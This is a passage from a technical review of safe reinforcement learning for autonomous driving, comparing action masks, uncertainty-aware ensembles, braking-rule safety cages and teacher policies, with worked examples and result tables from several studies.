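These limits apply to one car. For several cars, Isele and colleagues add the limits together, so five cars with the 15-metre margin have a combined limit of about 4% if every driver moves away and 46% if every driver moves closer.

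Halving the limit also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Without that assumption, the general one-sided limit is 1/(k² + 1), which raises the 0.9% to 1.7% and the 9.2% to 15.5%. But Chebyshev's inequality gives a very conservative limit. If the noise followed a bell curve exactly, the probability with the 15-metre margin and a driver who moves closer would be about 1%. Going outside the margin also does not always cause a crash, because the ego vehicle may still be able to react.

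The patent application acknowledges that the system assumes other drivers are not adversarial, which may not be reasonable on the road. A driver who speeds up without noticing the ego vehicle breaks this assumption just as a hostile driver would.

### What a mask gains over a penalty

Unlike a penalty, a mask still works after training. As *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, even a correctly designed reward cannot guarantee safe behaviour in situations unlike those in training. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested this by training ten policies with each of three safety rewards, one of which penalised a low time-to-collision, and running them on new maps without a safety layer. The safe behaviour did not carry over, so the researchers added a filter that works while the cars are driving.

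Masking also avoids having to choose a penalty size, and a false alarm does less lasting damage. In Honda's system, a false alarm blocks an action until the prediction changes, while in Baheri and colleagues' system it leaves a wrong penalty in the training data.

In Q-learning, a mask can also improve the targets. The survey describes a version in which the maximum in the Bellman target includes only the actions allowed in the next state. Suppose the network assigns an inflated value of 0.9 to a dangerous start and 0.6 to waiting. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary target is 0.81. If the mask removes the dangerous start, the target is 0.54, and this overestimate doesn't spread to earlier decisions.

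Masks can also speed up learning, because the policy has fewer actions to explore. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports this benefit in its review of earlier work on robots, cars and traffic signals, but lists probabilistic safety guarantees among the open questions.

### Dependence and delay

A policy that has always had a mask may drive badly without one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, measured this on recorded traffic from German highways. Their predictor computes every position another car could reach within physical limits and certain traffic rules, instead of a single path with a margin. They trained two types of network with and without the mask, then tested each trained network with and without it.

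| Training | Test | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no mask | no mask | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| no mask | mask | 0% | 87% |
| mask | mask | 0% | 75–88% |
| mask | no mask | 23–27% | much less often |

The policies trained with the mask had never experienced the dangerous situations they met once it was removed. Adding the mask only after training worked at least as well as using it throughout, so a designer who trains in simulation could leave it out until the car is in use. The mask reduced the number of training steps from three million to one million, but each step took about 5.5 seconds instead of 0.1 because the system had to check every possible action. As a result, training took about 16 times as long overall.

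The table also shows that masking made the policies more cautious, since every masked policy reached its goal less often than the unmasked ones. Krasowski and colleagues found this problem was worst in dense traffic, where the predicted regions left little free space.

A mask does not always slow the car down much. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) tested a mask at a junction with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians. The masked policy was about as fast as an unmasked one and much faster than a handwritten rule. The mask used the probability of completing the turn safely, computed in advance for about 23 million combinations of positions and speeds. The masked policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, but the simulator used the same model of other drivers and pedestrians as the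 mask.

### When every action is masked

Waiting is a good fallback for a car that has not yet entered the junction. It is much less useful mid-turn, where stopping leaves the car in the path of traffic, and a car at highway speed has no equivalent fallback.

In the earlier cut-in example, a slower car enters the lane 10 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it hits that car at about 4.5 m/s, and if it maintains speed, it hits at 10 m/s. If changing lanes is also unsafe, a mask that only sorts actions into safe and unsafe removes them all, without ranking the milder crash above the worse one. Isele and colleagues' system does not handle this case, because they designed it for a car that can stay where it is.

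Bouton and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Honda's intersection system, rank the actions instead. Their mask normally allows any action whose probability of success is above a threshold. If no action passes, the car takes the one with the highest probability, so the quality of the choice depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Full braking would be a simpler fallback and is reasonable at low speed, but it could cause a rear-end crash on a highway.

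Another approach is to avoid such situations in advance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires every allowed action to lead to a state in which at least one safe action remains. Krasowski and colleagues check this by adding an emergency stop to the end of each planned path. The system allows a path only if this stop would be safe, though the car never carries it out. If no path passes, a separate, provably safe cruise controller takes over and keeps the car in its lane. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends this kind of protection to intersections.

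These guarantees still depend on limits to what other drivers can do. In the highway tests, the researchers excluded crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind. This was a fair way to assess the policy because the other cars followed recorded paths and could not react to the ego vehicle. However, it leaves out some situations in which a real car might have no safe action.

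### Predicting a driver's decision

A constant-velocity forecast can detect a lane change only after the car has started to move sideways. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the driver's decision. Their model compares the drawback of slowing down behind another car with the risk of a collision when changing lanes, and includes the regret a driver might expect to feel about the wrong choice. Its inputs are speeds and distances that the ego vehicle can measure.

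The safety layer uses the predicted decision to project the cars' paths 0.7 seconds ahead. If the paths come too close, it overrides the policy's action, for example by cancelling a lane change or slowing down instead of speeding up. As in Ford's system, the rejected action goes into the replay buffer with a penalty.

Across 1,500 training runs on a simulated two-lane road, the system had no collisions, compared with 129 for a policy without the safety layer. However, the simulated drivers made their decisions with the same model that the safety layer used to predict them. Chen and colleagues had fitted that model to one person in a driving simulator, where it matched 83% of the person's decisions. The training runs never tested the system with drivers who did something the model did not predict, as that person did in the other 17% of decisions.

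## MIT's collision predictor that measures its own uncertainty

A collision predictor can make confident but wrong predictions about behaviour that wasn't in its training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) describes a predictor from MIT that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In the paper, a simulated vehicle has to get past a simulated pedestrian. The researchers had campus shuttles in mind, and Ford supported the work.

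This system chooses the vehicle's movements directly from its predictions, whereas in the systems described so far a predictor checks or corrects a separate policy. It scores 11 candidate movements, each with its own heading, and the vehicle follows the best one for one time step before the system scores them all again.

### Five networks, twenty runs each

A recurrent network predicts the probability of a collision from the pedestrian's size, recent positions and recent velocities, the vehicle's recent actions, the position of the goal and one candidate movement. Lütjens and colleagues trained five of these networks, each with different random starting weights and its own random sample of the recorded episodes. They drew the samples with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, so an episode can appear several times in one sample and not at all in another. If each sample is as large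 as the full record, it leaves out about 37% of the episodes.

Dropout, which switches off random units in a network, adds more variation. Each unit stays on with a probability of 0.7. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but here it stays active afterwards, so the same network's prediction varies slightly each time it runs. Running each of five networks 20 times gives 100 predictions per movement. The system takes their mean as the collision risk and their variance as the uncertainty. Generating these predictions took 32 milliseconds per step on a small cloud server.

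In familiar situations, the training data push all five networks towards similar predictions. In unfamiliar ones, the predictions depend more on each network's starting weights and data sample, so they tend to spread out. The researchers showed this with a toy version of the predictor, trained only with obstacles to the vehicle's right. When they put an obstacle on the left, the predictor wrongly rated some movements towards it as safe, but the variance for those movements was high.

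### When the lower risk loses

The vehicle takes the movement with the lowest cost:

cost = λ_v × variance + λ_c × mean collision probability + λ_g × time to goal

After training, the weights are λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. The next table uses invented predictions for two movements, with one prediction per network to keep the arithmetic short. Time is assumed to be in seconds.

| | Movement A | Movement B |
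|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision probabilities | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 42% | 13%, 14%, 15%, 16%, 17% |
| Mean | 10% | 15% |
| Variance | 0.0256 | 0.0002 |
| Time to goal | 5 s | 5.5 s |
| Cost of variance | 5.12 | 0.04 |
| Cost of mean risk | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Cost of time | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| Total | 17.62 | 14.79 |

Without the variance term, A would have the better score, 12.50 against B's 14.75, since lower is better. With it, B scores better despite its higher mean risk and longer route, because one network predicts a high collision risk for A, which makes A's 10% mean risk unreliable.

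When no movement is clearly safe and the times to the goal are equal, the weights can make the vehicle choose a certain collision over a movement on which the networks are split. If half the predictions for a movement are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25 and the two risk terms add up to 62.5. If all the predictions are 1, the variance is zero and the terms add up to 25.

### From a bonus to a penalty

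During training, the weight λ_v rises linearly from −50,000 to 200. It is negative for the first 99.6% of the rise, and while it is negative, the "penalty" rewards trying movements with uncertain outcomes. At −50,000, a variance of 0.001 lowers the cost by 50, twice the cost of a collision that is certain to happen.

Lütjens and colleagues increase λ_v, the weight on uncertainty, during training because a vehicle that avoids uncertainty from the start hardly explores. Averaging 100 predictions also smooths out the random differences that would otherwise lead it to try new movements. They tested the rising weight by putting a fixed obstacle between the vehicle and its goal. Early in training, the collision estimates were still meaningless, so the time term drove the vehicle straight at the obstacle. With a constant λ_v and the obstacle close to the start, training got stuck on a policy that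 crashed in 80% of runs. With the rising weight, it escaped to a better policy in an average of five training sessions. When the obstacle was farther away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

### Why not just slow down?

Seeking out uncertain movements is acceptable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained real robots (a small drone and a radio-controlled car) and wanted any crashes to be gentle. They also combined bootstrapping with dropout, but multiplied the estimated collision risk by the square of the robot's speed. Uncertainty raised the risk estimate, so the robot slowed down in unfamiliar places and sped up as it gained experience.

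Lütjens and colleagues reject slowing down or stopping as a general answer because it is not always safe, for example on a highway or near someone who is trying to cause a collision. For a similar reason, the simulated truck in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) stops when uncertainty is too high only if it can do so before the intersection. Otherwise, it follows the policy's action.

The MIT vehicle instead steers away from the region where the predictions are uncertain. This requires free space elsewhere, which a car with traffic on both sides may not have. Braking could then still be its best choice.

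Each network first computes a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The MIT system measures the spread of the probabilities, but Kahn and colleagues measured the spread of the raw scores, because the conversion can hide disagreement. Suppose five networks give raw scores of −12, −10, −8, −6 and −4. The standard deviation is 2.8, but the probabilities all lie between 0% and 1.8%, and their variance would add only 0.01 to the MIT cost. Adding one standard deviation to the mean raw score, as Kahn and colleagues' formula allows, raises the estimated risk from 0.03% to 0.6%. The MIT measure is therefore least able to detect disagreement when all the networks predict safety, even if their raw scores differ widely.

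### Noise, missing data and uncooperative pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues trained the system with simulated pedestrians who cooperate to avoid collisions, then changed its inputs in four ways. They added random errors to positions (standard deviation 0.5 m) and velocities (0.5 m/s), dropped 20% of the observations, hid the pedestrian's velocity, or hid the pedestrian's position. The baseline had the same design and training but gave the variance no weight.

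The researchers report the variance summed over all 11 movements. Dividing by 11 gives the average per movement, which cannot exceed about 0.25.

| Test | Summed variance | Average per movement | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | 0.03 | similar |
| Added noise | 0.82 | 0.07 | fewer |
| Hidden velocity | 1.37 | 0.12 | fewer |
| Dropped observations | 1.93 | 0.18 | similar |
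| Hidden position | 2.41 | 0.22 | fewer |

The variance rose in all four unfamiliar tests, and collisions fell in three of them. The size of the improvement is unclear because the collision rates appear only as bars in a chart, without numbers.

With dropped observations, the variance was more than five times its normal level. The system reached the goal faster than the baseline but crashed about as often, possibly because the variance rose by a similar amount for every movement. Adding the same penalty to all 11 candidates doesn't change which one ranks best. The variance helps only if it is higher in the dangerous direction than in others, and a total over all movements cannot show whether it was.

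In another test, the pedestrians no longer cooperated, but the uncertainty did not rise significantly. The researchers' opening example of a danger the system should recognise is similar, an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. Their other explanation is that dropout tends to be overconfident. The first would be harmless if the predictions were still right, but the second would mean that the system missed the danger. Collision counts could help tell them apart, but the researchers give none for this test.

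### Ensembles on a simulated highway

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) applied the idea to a truck on a three-lane highway. They trained an ensemble, a group of ten Q-networks that do the same job, on different samples of experience. To keep the networks from becoming too alike, they added the output of a second network with fixed random weights to each one.

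For each action, the system divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their mean. In ordinary traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01, so the researchers set the limit at 0.02. The truck takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those below the limit. If no action is below it, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

All the cars in training had desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. In one test, a stationary vehicle stood in the truck's lane while slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary deep Q-network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave the highest value to maintaining speed, but its uncertainty exceeded the limit as soon as the stationary vehicle came within sensor range, at 200 metres, and the truck braked hard and stopped in time. The truck needs 78 metres to stop from 25 m/s, but Ford's rule would not have triggered braking until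 the gap was 75 metres.

In a second test, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s (198 km/h). The ordinary network changed lanes in front of it and caused a crash. With the ensemble, the limit on the ratio was 0.02. The ratio was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently, so the truck waited until the car had passed. The limit only narrowly separated the two actions. Each test was a single demonstration, so the results do not show how often the method would prevent a crash.

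In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) report that the uncertainty check removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in unfamiliar ones. But the fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the limit for normal actions, so some of the benefit may have come from stronger braking.

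Choosing the limit is harder while a policy is still learning. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that the size of the uncertainty isn't known in advance and changes during training. They set the limit at a percentile of recent uncertainty values and let an expert policy take over briefly when the uncertainty exceeds it. This improved the success rate at simulated intersections by 5–7%. On the road, such a limit would adjust during a long drive through unfamiliar traffic and gradually stop treating that traffic as unusual.

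### Adjusting a safety filter

Uncertainty can also control how strict a separate safety layer is. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The safety layer makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies a formula for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge. The uncertainty estimate includes both the disagreement among five networks and the spread of outcomes that each one predicts. The safety layer becomes looser when the uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and stricter when it is above.

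The next table gives results for left turns in dense traffic with one of the two filters tested. A violation is a collision or a breach of the traffic rules, and "frozen" means the car ran out of time because it made too little progress.

| | Success | Violations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 9.1% | 7.6% | 83.5% |
| Filter adjusted for uncertainty | 87.1% | 8.8% | 4.1% |

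The adjusted filter kept most of the safety benefit without bringing the car to a standstill. However, Li and colleagues chose the filter's settings by searching for the lowest violation rate, which can favour settings that keep the car from moving. A looser fixed filter might have closed much of the gap with the adjusted one, since the adjustment loosens the filter about 95% of the time. Violations in almost 9% of turns are also far too many for a real car.

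Increasing the ensemble from three networks to five improved the results, but seven or ten brought no consistent gain.

### Does disagreement reveal errors in real traffic?

In simulation, researchers can make an unfamiliar situation as extreme as a car doing 55 m/s. Recorded traffic is a harder test because unfamiliar situations often differ only subtly from familiar ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) predicted cars' movements five seconds ahead on German highways. One version estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks, and another used dropout. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for dropout, where 1 would be a perfect match, so uncertainty accounted for only about 11% of the variation in error.

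The ensemble's disagreement was also much too small. Chugh and Dorn used it to draw regions that should have contained a car's true position 95% of the time. The regions contained it 25% of the time when the networks had the same design and 42% when the designs varied. All the networks trained on the same data, so bootstrapped networks like MIT's might disagree more.

Letting each network also predict the randomness in a car's motion raised the figure to 62%. Measuring the errors on 685 separate traffic scenes and enlarging the regions to match then raised it to 95%. This correction, called conformal prediction, works only if new traffic resembles those 685 scenes. It also gives the right coverage only on average, so it cannot be used to tell which individual forecasts are wrong.

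*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested whether uncertainty can detect distribution shift, using recorded traffic in which some test scenes came from cities and weather absent from the training data. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Two ensembles of five networks scored 52.1% and 50.9%, slightly worse than single networks of the same types. The ensembles' uncertainty was therefore almost useless for recognising new surroundings. This doesn't prove that the ensembles missed dangerous errors, because a predictor may still work well in a new city.

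De Vita and colleagues' method scored 71%. A network predicts the second half of a car's observed path from the first half, and the method measures how much training on the result would change the network. Both halves have already happened, so it needs no future data. In a driving simulator, the method also distinguished safe runs from runs one second before a crash, with scores of 96% to 99.9%. One second is short notice, since braking at 4 m/s² for that long removes only 4 m/s of speed.

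Ensembles can fail this way because their networks share a design and much of their data, so they can make the same mistake. *UfM* (2026) describes an extreme case in networks that estimate distance from camera images. In very unfamiliar outdoor scenes, the estimates may differ by about a metre while all of them are wrong by tens or hundreds of metres, so the low variance makes a useless estimate look reliable. A confident wrong prediction also contributed to a robotaxi crash, which the section on Zoox covers.

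More networks would not help with a danger that is missing from the inputs. The MIT predictor receives a pedestrian's position, velocity and size, so someone looking at a phone can produce the same inputs as someone watching the vehicle. Suppose the two are equally common, and the true collision risk is 21% for the person on the phone and 1% for the other. With enough training, all five networks would predict 11% with little variance, which is wrong for both people. Hiding the position raised the variance in the MIT tests because the networks had trained with that information. The absence of information they never trained with would not raise it. If the Ford and Michigan predictor lacks the sideways positions of other cars, five copies of it could all predict that the lane ahead will stay clear while a car is already drifting into it.

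## Surrey's braking rules: what a policy learns from being corrected

In Krasowski and colleagues' highway tests, policies trained with a mask crashed often once the researchers removed it. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) reports a similar test at the University of Surrey with a much better result. The safety layer is a pair of handwritten braking rules, called safety cages, that override a car-following policy during training and also penalise it. The researchers then switched the rules off to see what the policy had learned.

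### Minimum braking from headway and time-to-collision

The ego vehicle follows one other car along a single lane and tries to stay two seconds behind it. One rule uses headway and the other uses time-to-collision. Each sets a minimum amount of braking, as a share of the maximum:

| Headway | Minimum braking | Time-to-collision | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 1.6 s | none | over 2.5 s | none |
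| 1.6 to 1.0 s | 20% rising to 50% | 2.5 to 1.5 s | 0% rising to 50% |
| 1.0 to 0.5 s | 50% rising to 100% | 1.5 to 1.0 s | 50% rising to 100% |
| 0.5 s or less | 100% | 1.0 s or less | 100% |

The car applies the largest of three braking values, the two minimums and the policy's own, so an override can only add braking. This avoids the flaw in Ford's published rule, which could replace "brake hard" with "maintain speed".

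In the earlier example, the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car doing 24 m/s. The headway of 1.2 seconds requires 40% braking, while the time-to-collision of 6 seconds requires none, so the ego vehicle brakes at 40% unless the policy is already braking harder. If both vehicles are doing 30 m/s with 20 metres between them, the gap passes Ford's check, but the headway rule requires 83% braking.

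The rules require too little braking for a stationary vehicle, although they take effect early enough. At 30 m/s, the time-to-collision rule takes effect at a gap of 75 metres, and a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop in 56 metres. But the required braking builds up gradually and is only about 30% when the gap has shrunk to 56 metres. If 8 m/s² is the car's maximum and the policy doesn't brake harder than the rules require, the car hits the stationary vehicle at about 13 m/s. The Surrey simulations never include this case, because the leading car always drives at 12 m/s or more.

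### Two networks and a small penalty

The policy controls the pedals with a single number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). A deep Q-network can't list a value for every pedal position, so Kuutti and colleagues use deep deterministic policy gradient, which has two networks. The actor outputs a pedal position, and the critic estimates its Q-value. Training adjusts the actor toward pedal positions with higher estimated Q-values.

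The actor's inputs are the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, the relative speed of the car ahead, and the headway. The larger version has three hidden layers of 50 units and a recurrent layer of 16 units. The smaller version has one hidden layer of 50 units and no recurrent layer. The researchers left the smaller version's settings untuned to see how the rules would affect a poor policy.

The reward is highest at a headway of two seconds, with a little extra for moving towards it. The policy loses 0.1 points for each step in which it breaches a rule. The simulation runs at 25 steps a second, and the best five-minute episodes earn about 7,500 points, or one point per step, so the penalty is about a tenth of the normal reward per step.

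Over 5,000 training episodes, the larger network collided 30 times without the rules and never with them. A third version had the overrides but no penalty. All three versions reached the same final reward, and the one with both overrides and penalty reached it first.

### Ten hours with the rules switched off

Kuutti and colleagues then tested four trained policies without the rules. Each drove 120 runs of up to five minutes, with varying road grip and a leading car that braked hard about once an hour.

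| | Larger, no rules in training | Larger, rules in training | Smaller, no rules in training | Smaller, rules in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Minimum headway | 1.53 s | 1.69 s | 0 s | 0.79 s |
| Average headway | 2.02 s | 2.02 s | 1.31 s | 2.03 s |
| Smallest gap | 15.3 m | 13.4 m | 0 m | 5.8 m |
| Highest closing speed | 10.7 m/s | 9.3 m/s | 13.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s |

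The paper gives no time-to-collision figures for these tests, although one of the two rules depends on it.

The minimum headways show how far each policy still relied on the rules. The larger policy trained with them kept a headway of at least 1.69 seconds, so the headway rule would not have acted once in ten hours. By contrast, Ford's overrides never fell to zero, even after long retraining. Surrey's smaller policy had learned to avoid crashes, but its headway fell as low as 0.79 seconds, where the rule would have required 71% braking.

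For the larger network, the benefit of training with the rules is small. Neither version crashed, and the difference in minimum headway comes from a single moment for each policy. The version trained with the rules had the shorter minimum gap, at 13.4 metres, but its headway was always at least 1.69 seconds. The car was therefore travelling at less than 8 m/s at that point, which makes the short gap less worrying.

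The test was also short. At one hard stop an hour, each policy faced only about ten in its ten hours. A policy that didn't crash in any of them could still have a true crash rate of about one in four hard stops.

### A leading car trained to cause crashes

Adversarial testing produces many more emergencies. As in the stress tests described earlier, a second program learns to cause crashes, here by controlling the leading car. Its reward at each step is 1 divided by the ego vehicle's headway in seconds, capped at 100, so it earns 0.5 points at two seconds and 10 at a tenth of a second.

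Kuutti and colleagues trained three of these adversaries per policy in each of two speed ranges, with 2,500 episodes per adversary. The first range, 17–40 m/s, matched the speeds used to train the policy. The second, 12–30 m/s, included lower speeds than those in training and made collisions easier to provoke.

Both larger policies kept a safe distance throughout. The one trained with the rules had a slightly longer and much steadier minimum headway. The smaller policy trained without the rules kept crashing. The smaller policy trained with them avoided collisions, but the adversary learned to reduce that policy's headway considerably in the lower speed range. The paper shows these results as curves, without collision counts.

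An adversary's failure to find collisions is good evidence of safety only if the adversary is competent. This one probably was, because it found collisions with the weakest policy, and the same method had earlier found more than 11,000 collisions in other learned driving systems. But it could only change the leading car's speed, so the tests never included a car cutting in, which is one of the manoeuvres that a distance rule handles worst.

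### Why the smaller network needed the rules

A collision ends the episode, so a policy that keeps hitting the car ahead gathers short, similar runs and seldom reaches the steady two-second gap that earns the most reward. When the rules brake in time, the episode continues, and the training data include much more ordinary car following. Kuutti and colleagues similarly explain the result by saying that the rules remove dangerous actions from the search and keep the car in fewer situations, so the network has less to explore.

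The larger network crashed 30 times but still learned to drive well without this help. The smaller one crashed in all 120 test runs, but this does not prove that a network of its size can't learn the task alone. It also lacked the recurrent layer, and it might have learned with different settings. The paper does not mention repeating the training, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

### Which action goes into the record

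Whether an override teaches a policy to drive safely or to depend on the rule is partly determined by how the override is recorded. Suppose the ego vehicle is close behind a slower car. The policy chooses "accelerate", but the rule brakes instead, and the outcome is worth −1. Accelerating would have caused a crash, worth −10. The policy has chosen "brake" itself at other times, so it already values braking at −1.

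| What the algorithm records | Learned value of "accelerate" | Learned value of "brake" | Choice without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen action, no penalty | −1 | −1 | either |
| chosen action, penalty of 3 | −4 | −1 | brake |
| replacement action with its good outcome | no data | −1 | depends on the network's guess |

In the first case, the policy learns to rely on the rule to correct it. Accelerating seems as good as braking, which is true only while the rule is on. In the second case, the penalty correctly ranks accelerating below braking, though −4 still understates the danger. The second way of recording also worked best in the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

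For the third case, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning on the actions actually carried out arrives at the correct values for a world without overrides. The proof requires the car to keep trying every action in every situation, which a reliable safety rule prevents. If the car never accelerates at close range, the network has to estimate the result from other situations, such as long gaps where accelerating was a good idea.

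Kuutti and colleagues do not state which action they recorded. They also apply the penalty whenever a rule is "breached", which could mean that the car is too close or that the policy is braking too gently. If being too close counts as a breach, every action at that step brings the same penalty, so the penalty mainly discourages the policy from getting close.

With continuous pedal control, if the rule requires 40% braking, the car does the same thing whether the policy chose no braking, 20% braking or full throttle. If the algorithm records the policy's chosen action without a penalty, the critic should learn the same value for all three choices, so the actor isn't trained towards any of them. A fixed penalty doesn't help much, because 20% braking and no braking would still score the same. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would favour 20% braking.

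The Surrey policies may have done so well alone because their reward already favours a two-second headway. That reward could teach a policy to keep its distance even if it learned nothing from the overrides. A lane-changing policy rewarded for driving faster has more incentive to choose actions that its safety layer would override.

### A drone without its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* measured how penalizing a policy according to the size of each correction affects its dependence on the safety filter. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight while staying within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The filter made the smallest change to each action that would keep the drone within those limits. The training algorithm recorded the action the policy had chosen and subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the correction from the reward. The researchers then scored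 the same policies with and without the filter on how closely they followed the path, with a maximum score of 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

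With a weak penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, although the scores varied widely between runs. A designer who looked only at the first column would pick a weight of 1, because it scores highest, and get a policy that depends heavily on the filter.

The unfiltered scores measure path-following rather than safety. The penalty taught the drone to follow its path well on its own, but every version still broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter. Stronger penalties reduced the number of violations, but even the strongest did not prevent them all.

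The Surrey study does not compare overrides with and without the penalty. The researchers trained a larger policy with overrides alone but do not report how it drove once the rules were turned off.

### A teacher that gradually steps back

Withdrawing the help during training is one way to reduce a policy's dependence on it. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for highway lane changes. They warn that with frequent intervention a policy may "depend excessively on the external controller". Their safety layer is another learned policy, the teacher, which they trained in a simpler simulation that rewarded it only for moving.

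The student policy drives until its safety cost exceeds a threshold, and the teacher then drives for the rest of the episode. The cost is zero when the headway is at least 1.2 seconds. Below that, it is

1 − headway / 1.2 s

A headway of 0.9 seconds gives a cost of 0.25. After each block of 4,000 steps, the threshold changes:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (target share − recent share)

A share is the proportion of steps that the teacher drives. A target share of 5% gave the best reward. With that target, a recent share of 15% lowers the threshold by 0.05, so the teacher steps in earlier. A recent share of 1% raises it by 0.02, so the student can get slightly closer to other cars.

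The algorithm stores the teacher's steps and the student's steps in separate buffers and draws fewer teacher steps as the teacher drives less. It also gives less weight to teacher actions that the student is unlikely to choose. The risky step that triggers a takeover stays in the student's buffer with its cost, so the student learns from its own mistakes as well as from the teacher's driving.

The next table gives the results in medium traffic.

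| | Episodes with a crash | Average safety cost | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 1% | 0.25 | 18.8 m/s |
| Student before training | 75% | 1.96 | 20.3 m/s |
| Student trained with the adaptive teacher | 1% | 0.11 | 21.8 m/s |
| Student trained with fixed intervention | 6% | 0.28 | 19.3 m/s |

The student ended up faster than its teacher and kept better distances, so it did more than copy it. The higher crash rate with fixed intervention is consistent with the warning about dependence but is not direct evidence for it, because Huang and colleagues do not compare the same student with and without the teacher. The student may simply have learned less well under fixed intervention.

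The student did worse in traffic recorded on US Highway 101, where 9% of episodes ended in a crash. Some of the increase may have occurred because the recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle. The student still did better than a standard method that limits the average safety cost without a teacher, which crashed in 15% of episodes.

### Keeping the safety layer on

Other researchers accept the policy's dependence on the safety layer and never remove the layer. Oh and colleagues showed that this does not reduce final performance if the filter is perfect. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter with no safety term in the task reward, and evaluates the policy and filter together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy trained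 this way does not need to be safe on its own, but it has little protection if the filter fails or misses a danger.

Yan and colleagues also keep their safe-distance rule on throughout, and they build it into the reward. The reward is the ego vehicle's speed divided by the desired speed when it keeps a safe distance, and zero otherwise.

The rule also decides which of the eleven networks controls the car. The first network chooses among four actions: faster, slower, maintain speed and change lane. If the rule rejects its choice, a network trained on the other three actions chooses next. If the rule rejects that choice too, a network trained on the remaining two takes over. The eleven networks consist of one for all four actions, one for each of the four sets of three, and one for each of the six pairs.

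The printed algorithm stores each step only for the network whose action the car carried out. The first network therefore gets no record of its rejected choices and may keep making them, as in the third case of the earlier example. This does no harm while the rule is on, but the study does not test the trained system without it.

In ordinary two-lane traffic, the system had no collisions in training or testing. The researchers then made some cars in the next lane cut in when the ego vehicle came near. The next table gives the share of episodes without a collision in this adversarial traffic.

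| | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 0% | 5.0% |
| Safe-distance mask | 75.5% | 38.0% |
| Mask with adjusted lane rules | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% |
| Full system without the choice of networks | 74.3% | 38.8% |

The adjusted lane rules made a large difference. Among other changes, they count a car close to the line between two lanes as being in both, so the ego vehicle can react before the car has fully moved over. Ford's check lacks this feature. In the last row, the safe distance appears to remain only in the reward, and most test episodes ended in a crash, so the reward alone did not teach the policy to be safe in this traffic.

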